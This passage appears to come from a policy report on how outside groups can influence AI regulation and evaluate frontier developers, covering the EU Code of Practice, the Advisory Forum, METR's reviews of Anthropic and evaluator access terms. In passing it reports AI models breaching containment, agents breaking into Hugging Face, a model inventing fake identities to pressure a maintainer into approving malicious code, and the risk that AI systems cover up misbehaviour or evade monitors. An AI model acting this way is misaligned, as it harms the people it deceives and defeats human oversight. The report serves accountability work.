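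The AI Office appears to take the commitment seriously. According to Mondaq, it asked some developers about independent external evaluations in its first formal requests for information.

### Discrimination and the final bargain

Rights groups were less successful. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to address, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for moving large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there.

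The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but it does not prove that they caused the change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters' own argument for it was that a developer cannot know every use of its model, so the companies that build products on the model should be responsible for uses that infringe human rights.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) complained that the first draft of the GPAI Code of Practice covered bias last and too narrowly, which it said contrasted with the weight of existing research (CDT, 2024). CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had read the AI Act too narrowly by tying systemic risks to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas the Act itself mentions discrimination and harm to privacy. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter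 on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) added that an international scientific report already treats biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms.

De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, reported that Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry". Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence let officials "rubber stamp" the result.

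The final text was a compromise that still leaves fundamental rights off the list of specified risks but requires developers to draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, considering a broad set of factors. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that "important provisions" on fundamental rights and copyright were secure, while developers had won "important concessions". Some groups had stayed, one had left and several members of Parliament had protested, so it is impossible to tell which tactic led to the partial recovery.

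After the experts handed over the text, nobody could reopen individual clauses. One member of Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse developers, in some circumstances, from keeping energy-use information that the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. A group that wants a particular change therefore needs to secure it during drafting.

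### The Advisory Forum

The working groups ended with the Code, but the AI Act also provides for a permanent Advisory Forum. It brings companies, academics and civil society together to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The call for members closed in September 2025, and seven months later the AI Office had neither announced the members nor given a clear timetable.

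In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals, most of them researchers, wrote to the head of the AI Office. In their letter, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they said that without the Forum, influence often depended on established networks and proximity to Brussels. They added that groups with uncertain funding needed predictable dates to plan their staffing.

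The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) coordinated the letter. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) gave an example of the harm caused by the delay. The Commission had tested its proposed changes to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, in "Reality Checks" with a small group mostly from industry.

The Commission appointed 174 Forum members on 1 June 2026, from more than 700 applications. The letter may have sped up the appointments. But the Commission appointed its Scientific Panel on the same day (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so it may simply have wanted both bodies in place before enforcement began in August.

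Only 36 members of the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum, about a fifth of the total, represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but academics can also count as non-commercial, so this share alone does not show a breach. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have seats, as do trade associations such as DigitalEurope.

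The Forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026, about 14 months after the call for members closed. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* also reports the election of two co-chairs, Lázaro Cabrera for non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese company Starkdata, for commercial members. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. It is too early to say whether that advice will change anything.

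The Forum's formal powers are modest. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, members serve two-year terms, attend plenary meetings and subgroups, and write opinions when the Commission or the Board requests them. The Forum has met twice, while the same page also refers to a fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a separate body for the Code's signatories.

Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the advisory forum must publish an annual report. Non-profit members could ask for the report to list each piece of advice next to the European Commission's response, since it may otherwise record only that meetings took place.

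### Since the AI Office gained its powers

Since 2 August 2026 outside groups have been able to approach an enforcer, but most have no formal right to complain about a frontier model. The public complaints tool covers certain AI systems but not the duties on model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Only a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, can use the channel for complaints about those duties. It must sign the complaint, give reasons for it and explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider.

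A watchdog with evidence about a model could look for a downstream provider willing to file a complaint. A non-profit that offers its own tool built on a commercial model might itself qualify as a downstream provider. A developer's staff and contractors can report anonymously through the whistleblower channel, so groups that advise them should know how the channel works.

The Future of Life Institute has suggested that a person or organisation might also complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model developer. This route depends on an untested reading of the Act that predates the Commission's complaints tool, and it looks less promising because the tool excludes model duties.

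The Scientific Panel can prompt enforcement more directly. Its experts serve in a personal capacity, and a simple majority of them can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

The AI Act's scientific panel has already contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every such case, any effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Evaluators with relevant findings would probably achieve more by sending them to panel members than by waiting for a consultation.

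Groups with no formal role can also write public letters. Before enforcement began, SaferAI and others urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Some of the first requests went to such developers, but the Office may have planned that anyway.

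A group could ask members of Parliament to protect the 38 additional posts that the Commission has proposed for the AI Office, a more modest request that may be easier to win. The posts depend on the 2027 EU budget and would add about as many staff as the office's safety team has now.

Officials can also use evidence more easily when it fits how they assess compliance. For companies that signed the Code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to it. A submission about Google or OpenAI, which both signed, should therefore cite the relevant commitment in the Code. Meta has not signed, so a submission about it has to rely on the Act itself.

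Organisations that have no right to complain can still influence a regulator by publishing good evidence. In November 2023 AI Forensics and Amnesty International published an investigation into TikTok's possible effects on teenagers' health, as Renaissance Numérique recounts. Three months later the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under another EU law, though the investigation may not have been the reason.

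### Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the US test models by agreement with developers and choose outside partners the same way, as in CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined. Neither country's testing includes much formal public participation, so a group with a useful technical method has something to offer, while a consumer or rights group may struggle to get a meeting.

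Voluntary arrangements can bring access sooner than legal powers do. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the Commission had met the company four or five times and still had no access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission one of its models. Since August, however, the Commission has been able to require access and fine a developer that refuses.

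For evaluators, the British and American approach is faster than the EU's, but voluntary partnerships are easy to end. The EU's published Code, Forum seats and annual report give groups without technical skills more to work with. A group that has the resources to work in only one place should choose according to what it can offer.

### Who gets a seat

Even an open process favours organisations with staff in Brussels. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants in the Code process, which the AI Office could have published with almost no effort, but she never got one. Instead, she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

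Small groups can partly make up for their size by sharing the work. ECNL coordinates human-rights organisations and researchers around the Forum, and sent the Commission joint recommendations on its rules. One specialist who attends every meeting and reports to ten organisations may achieve more than ten members who each attend occasionally, but has to decide whose priorities come first when time is short.

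That matters especially for people whom AI systems harm. The signatories of the April letter included the European Disability Forum and the European Network Against Racism, which may notice problems that a test for dangerous capabilities would miss. But a seat on the Advisory Forum does not guarantee that affected people have a representative. Czechia's only member, Lukáš Benzl, chairs the Czech AI association and said he would represent its members and the country's AI sector.

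Organisations outside Europe and North America have even fewer opportunities to take part, although people there use the same models. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The study concentrated on Latin America and used African Union states for comparison. The experts considered civil society and academic researchers the most trustworthy participants in AI governance, but thought they lacked the power to shape results. They considered companies the least trustworthy, despite their essential technical knowledge.

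These are opinions, and the study does not measure anyone's actual influence, but its recommendations are useful for deciding where to start. Ebner and colleagues think that cooperation is most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared categories of risk, because countries can work on these without exchanging sensitive technical details. Latin America has no regional AI framework, so they recommend dialogues that include civil society before any attempt at a binding agreement. In the meantime, a group in São Paulo or Nairobi could work with one in Brussels on a joint submission. The Brussels group should share drafts early enough for its partner's comments to affect the text.

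### Signs of token consultation

Officials can consult widely and still give outsiders little chance to change a decision. There were several warning signs of this in the Code process, though the evidence for some of them comes from participants' accounts.

| Sign | What happened with the Code | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Late papers | Deadlines for speaking slots passed before participants had seen the document | A minimum reading period |
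| Different versions of the text | US companies allegedly saw the latest text alone | The same draft for everyone on the same day |
| No record of private meetings | Participants did not receive minutes of the developers' workshops | Published minutes, with trade secrets removed |
| Consultation after the main decisions | The civil society workshop came after the third draft | A meeting before the next draft |
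| No published reasons | Participants in consultations rarely learn how officials used their comments | A public response to each main argument |

A text that stays the same through several rounds of comment is another bad sign, but change alone proves little. The Code changed a great deal between the second and third drafts, but on discrimination and copyright it moved towards what companies had asked for.

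A participating group can keep a list of its requests and record after each draft whether the drafters accepted each one, rejected it with reasons or ignored it. If they have ignored nearly all of them after two rounds, the group's time is probably better spent on members of Parliament or national ministries. The group can publish the list when it leaves, so that officials cannot cite its attendance as support for the final text.

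## Examining models and records inside the companies

An outside organisation given access to an AI company may test a model, review the risk report in which the company argues that its models are safe enough, investigate an incident, or audit whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework. These jobs need different access and support different conclusions. For example, a test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company followed its own rules when it found out. Until the Illinois audit begins in 2028, American developers largely decide for themselves which organisations to admit and on what terms.

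### The access each job needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. The paper aims to help define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice calls for but does not define.

An evaluator with black-box access to a model can only send it prompts and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model for a test. Evaluators may also receive training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Some evaluators get no time with a model before release, while others get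 more than 20 working days. The evaluator Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels for testing dangerous capabilities. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, which suits a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and is for step-changes in capability or cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The other three jobs depend more on records and conversations with staff, as this rough guide shows.

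| Job | Model | Information | Time | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | AL2 or AL3 for a large jump in capability, with a version that does not refuse | The company's own tests and safeguards | Several weeks before release | Mostly to sort out technical problems |
| Reviewing a risk report | Little or none | The unredacted report and the data behind it | Several weeks, ideally before the company relies on the report | With the people who wrote it |
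| Investigating an incident | The version involved, with the same tools | Complete activity logs | An early start, before records change or disappear | With those who ran the system and those who stopped it |
| Auditing compliance | Usually none | Every version of the framework, and dated records of tests and decisions | Enough to cover the whole period under audit | In private, with staff at several levels |

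Better access mainly makes evaluators less likely to miss something when they test a model. A released model may refuse a dangerous request, so the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have helped. Limits on public use can also prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. But better access also creates risks. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and supervised reading rooms.

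A test can also affect people who aren't part of it. Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK institute, its Mythos 5 model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Before a test, the evaluator and the company should agree who is responsible for containing the model and who will tell the public if containment fails.

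Testing before release misses models that a company only uses internally. METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's later work at Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

A reviewer of a risk report mostly checks its argument. For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers can then learn what was wrong with the first version.

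Investigating an AI incident means reconstructing a known event. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could do this, covering the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings. It has since conducted a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Such investigations rely mainly on logs, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. Investigators therefore need to know whether the model could have altered its own records.

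Those records come partly from the systems that companies use to monitor their agents. METR staff tested such systems at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Each exercise lasted three weeks and revealed new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

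An auditor needs a written standard and evidence of what the company did. If a framework requires a certain test before staff may use a new model, the auditor compares the date of the test with the date of first use. This comparison needs less AI expertise than the other jobs, unless the framework contains a condition whose meaning is open to dispute.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The company holds most of the bargaining power before the work begins, and even more once the evaluator has spent months on it. An evaluator should therefore get the terms on scope, access, publication, redaction, timing and payment in writing at the start.

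The scope of a review can shrink after it begins. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to disclose the change, but an evaluator that cannot disclose such changes may appear to have approved something it never saw.

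A company that can veto publication can suppress an evaluator's conclusion, whereas a redaction right only lets it remove the information behind that conclusion. But if the redaction right covers all non-public information, the evaluator may be left with a conclusion that nobody else can check.

Evaluators should at least be free to say how much the redactions matter. METR did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could then give the report more weight than one missing key evidence.

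METR published its reviews of what Anthropic's February and August risk reports said about automated research in May and November, about three months after each report. That is early enough to influence the next report but probably too late to affect decisions about the models in question. METR charges the companies nothing but accepts free use of their models.

Companies also have reason to ask about an evaluator's security, particularly since one evaluator may work with several competitors. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.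 A smaller organisation should budget for security before asking for confidential records.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic set out standard terms for outside evaluators. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised an embedded team lasting, employee-like access so that it could verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

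NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge this in public | None named |
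| Third | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, instead lists these as material Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. Under that account, METR could still use the material to reach its conclusions, even if readers never see it.

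The third tier gives METR much of what it had asked for. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's reputation presumably helped, and a lesser-known evaluator may not get the same terms.

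SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Requiring approval is easier to justify here than elsewhere, because details of what a model can do with a pathogen might help an attacker. But NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, however fair both sides are. Anthropic could remove that incentive by setting the conditions for those extra rights in advance and limiting its veto to dangerous technical details.

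OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to the one METR has at Anthropic. Whether it is as good will depend mostly on publication rights, which are the subject of the reported dispute.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could plausibly satisfy that wording by hiring one firm for a narrow review and keeping control of the result. To hold the signatories to the pledge, an advocacy group could ask each company who its evaluator is and whether that evaluator can publish without permission.

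### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic's research is the most detailed public example of high-access work, and it shows how important the redaction terms are. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, figures on computing power and estimates of how much more efficient Anthropic's methods had become. Anthropic's two leading specialists on the question met the team often. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic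 withheld relevant information, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so there was roughly as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

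| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The second row better shows how fragile the estimate is, because at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

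Access to internal models also changed the estimate, which rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 with the addition of recent unreleased models, according to thezvi. Someone working only from public models could still have argued that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

METR guessed, without giving a confidence interval, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, that would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

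Staff reports are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's work. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress had only doubled, so that figure cannot describe the company as a whole. People may finish their own tasks much sooner and then wait for computing power or a colleague's decision. They may also overestimate the gain. METR itself called the surveys and interviews hard to interpret. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions alone, though they saw signs that this could change soon.

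METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Eleven weeks may therefore have been too short for that part of the work.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in Anthropic's methods, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

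In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

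The second reason is strong for details of methods that work, since competitors could copy them, but less convincing for forecasts or summary measures, which may be of little help in achieving the same results. An outsider cannot tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind. Anthropic was also about to list its shares, so it had more reason than usual to protect commercial information.

thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published one. That does not follow. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The full report, about 100 pages long, might well leave a reader less certain.

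Letting a second set of experts, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, read the confidential material and say whether they agreed with METR would solve part of the problem, although the public would still be unable to check METR's work. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers.

The terms of this assessment differ from those of the third tier. McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and the three categories that UA.News lists do not obviously include forecasts or overall measures of progress. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a much better test of those terms. If most of the important evidence is missing again, the narrow limits on redactions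 will have made little difference.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer some evidence on whether METR is willing to contradict the company. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

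METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found flaws in the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument ignored the possibility that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

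METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that a report can leave out most of the evidence even if nothing is redacted. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results.

The second disagreement was over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the study of acceleration, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

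METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

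Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from 2 than it was. Only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered this, which is probably the best argument for giving reviewers the unredacted report.

The November study also shows why frameworks need clearer thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but promised a separate analysis of where Anthropic stands under that policy, so Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed a threshold it wrote.

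### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors will check whether each developer has followed the law and its own framework, which can raise the same difficult questions as METR's reviews. For example, a framework might require extra security once AI has doubled the pace of research. An auditor could easily confirm that the company had not added the security, but to decide whether it should have, the auditor would have to determine whether AI had doubled the pace of research, a question METR spent 11 weeks on. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements has some merit in such cases.

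Auditors will need both auditing and technical skills. Large accounting firms know how to test records and controls but would need technical experts to assess disputed thresholds, while technical specialists would need help with the records and controls. A joint team is the obvious solution, provided the accountants do not overrule the specialists when a client objects.

Illinois legislators limited who may do an audit, so any organisation that wants the work should check the final statute to see which past or present dealings with a developer would disqualify it. Anthropic's standard for its own evaluators is that they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. A small firm that earns half its income from one audit client would fail that standard. A consultancy that also helps customers install the same developer's models might fail it too.

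METR, the evaluator with the most relevant experience, currently refuses company money, so it could not accept an audit fee from a developer. It could take part only by working for free or advising someone else. A pooled fund could solve this if developers paid into it and a public body chose and paid the auditors, but that would need a new law.

Readers will see only the published version of each audit, which will omit some material because the law protects company secrets. A policy organisation could press now for auditors to disclose, as METR did in November, whether the company removed anything, what kind of evidence it removed and how much the conclusions depended on that evidence. Developers could agree to this in their audit contracts even if the law does not require it.

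There may not be enough auditors, though the number needed looks manageable. Embedding a team as large as METR's at all six signatories of the White House agreement would take 36 people. Annual audits might need fewer, and the Illinois law may not cover every signatory. But few people have the expertise, and the AI companies are hiring them too. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which a small audit firm might not have the staff to do.

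### Companies choose their examiners

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

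Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. The two have similar day-to-day access, but evaluators lack the same authority because Anthropic can choose and remove them, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. METR has acknowledged the pressure this creates, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

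METR's record is the best reply. METR told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, described its own speed-up too favourably and removed most of the important evidence. Anthropic still gave METR more access after the critical review in May. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, so they did not simply confirm what they already believed.

But this record only shows that METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic while Anthropic tolerated it. None of these findings forced the company to delay a model or give up revenue. An evaluator can't know whether a company would keep it on after a disagreement with those consequences until one happens, so the power to appoint and dismiss evaluators should eventually move from the companies to someone else, even if the present evaluators behave well.

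### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access exposes evaluators to the same volume of documents as an employee. He said a small team would spend most of its time keeping up, and its findings would come from the areas it happened to reach. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

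John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. His view is compatible with Krell's, since even a small team can be much better than none.

Krell is right if the job is to certify the whole company. METR's November study took about half a person-year to examine one main question, and the team still lost a planned check and was unsure about bottlenecks. Six people could perhaps answer ten questions of that size in a year. That is enough to be useful if the evaluator chooses the questions itself and publishes the list, so that readers can see which subjects nobody examined. Picking a few records at random would also help, because staff who do not know which files the evaluator will request cannot prepare only those files.

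### False comfort

An evaluator's approval can make a company look safer than the evidence justifies. Twice this year, METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but rejected part of how the company had presented it. Reporting only the agreement would make these critical reviews look like endorsements.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a claim that evidence can clearly confirm or refute, and companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a test of a model's intentions may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra proposes publishing the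 evidence so that many researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

Anthropic would presumably answer that some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, and that this is why it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. That is clearly right for the details of a biological weapon, but much more doubtful for figures on the pace of AI research, because the public debate over slowing down depends on them. Cotra's argument also applies less to narrow compliance checks. For example, an auditor can determine from records whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours, without any new science.

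An evaluator can guard against misuse of its approval by putting the main qualification in the same sentence as the conclusion. METR did this in November, when it opened its summary by agreeing that the risk was low and adding that the early warning threshold might already have been crossed. An evaluator can also require in its contract that the company quote that sentence in full whenever it publicly refers to the review.

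## Checking companies' conduct from public evidence

An organisation without access to the inside of an AI company can still check a good deal of the company's conduct. Developers publish safety frameworks, document their models and make promises, and anyone can compare these with what the companies visibly do. California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework.

### What outsiders can see

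| Evidence | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which tests and safeguards the company promises, and when | Whether staff follow it |
| Model documentation, such as a system card (a developer's report on a new model) | Which tests the company ran and what it concluded | Tests it left out, and most models it never released |
| Old versions of a policy | When a promise became weaker or stronger | The reason, unless the company gives one |
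| Release dates | Whether the documentation came out on time | When staff began to use the model |
| Corporate filings and agreements with regulators | What duties the directors have | What the directors discussed |
| Public promises | A standard the company chose for itself | What the company meant by vague words |

Some checks take minutes. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings on dangerous capabilities "with each frontier model release". One such release was the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which Goldman (2026) covered on 5 February 2026 in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. The model's system card has the same date, so OpenAI kept the promise in that case.

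Outsiders can only partly check other promises. Not For Private Gain (2026) tracks the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure. The group thinks the most important one is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. An outsider can confirm that this duty exists but not what the directors considered when they voted.

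### A procedure for checking a promise

1. Copy the exact wording, with its version and date. Note the verb ("will" or "may") and any condition attached to it.
2. Archive the promise and the evidence against it before contacting the company, which can edit its own website.
3. Ask the company whether it accepts the facts, how it reads the promise, and which document it considers legally binding. Give it a deadline.
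4. Publish the wording, the evidence, the finding and the company's reply together, and say how confident the finding is.

Software can do much of the archiving, but people still have to decide which edits matter. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of company policies, each with a hash, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. In July 2026 it flagged a change to one of OpenAI's frameworks that was just a new link in the references.

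The fourth step is easy to get wrong under time pressure. On the day it published its report on the case described below, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in the article and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

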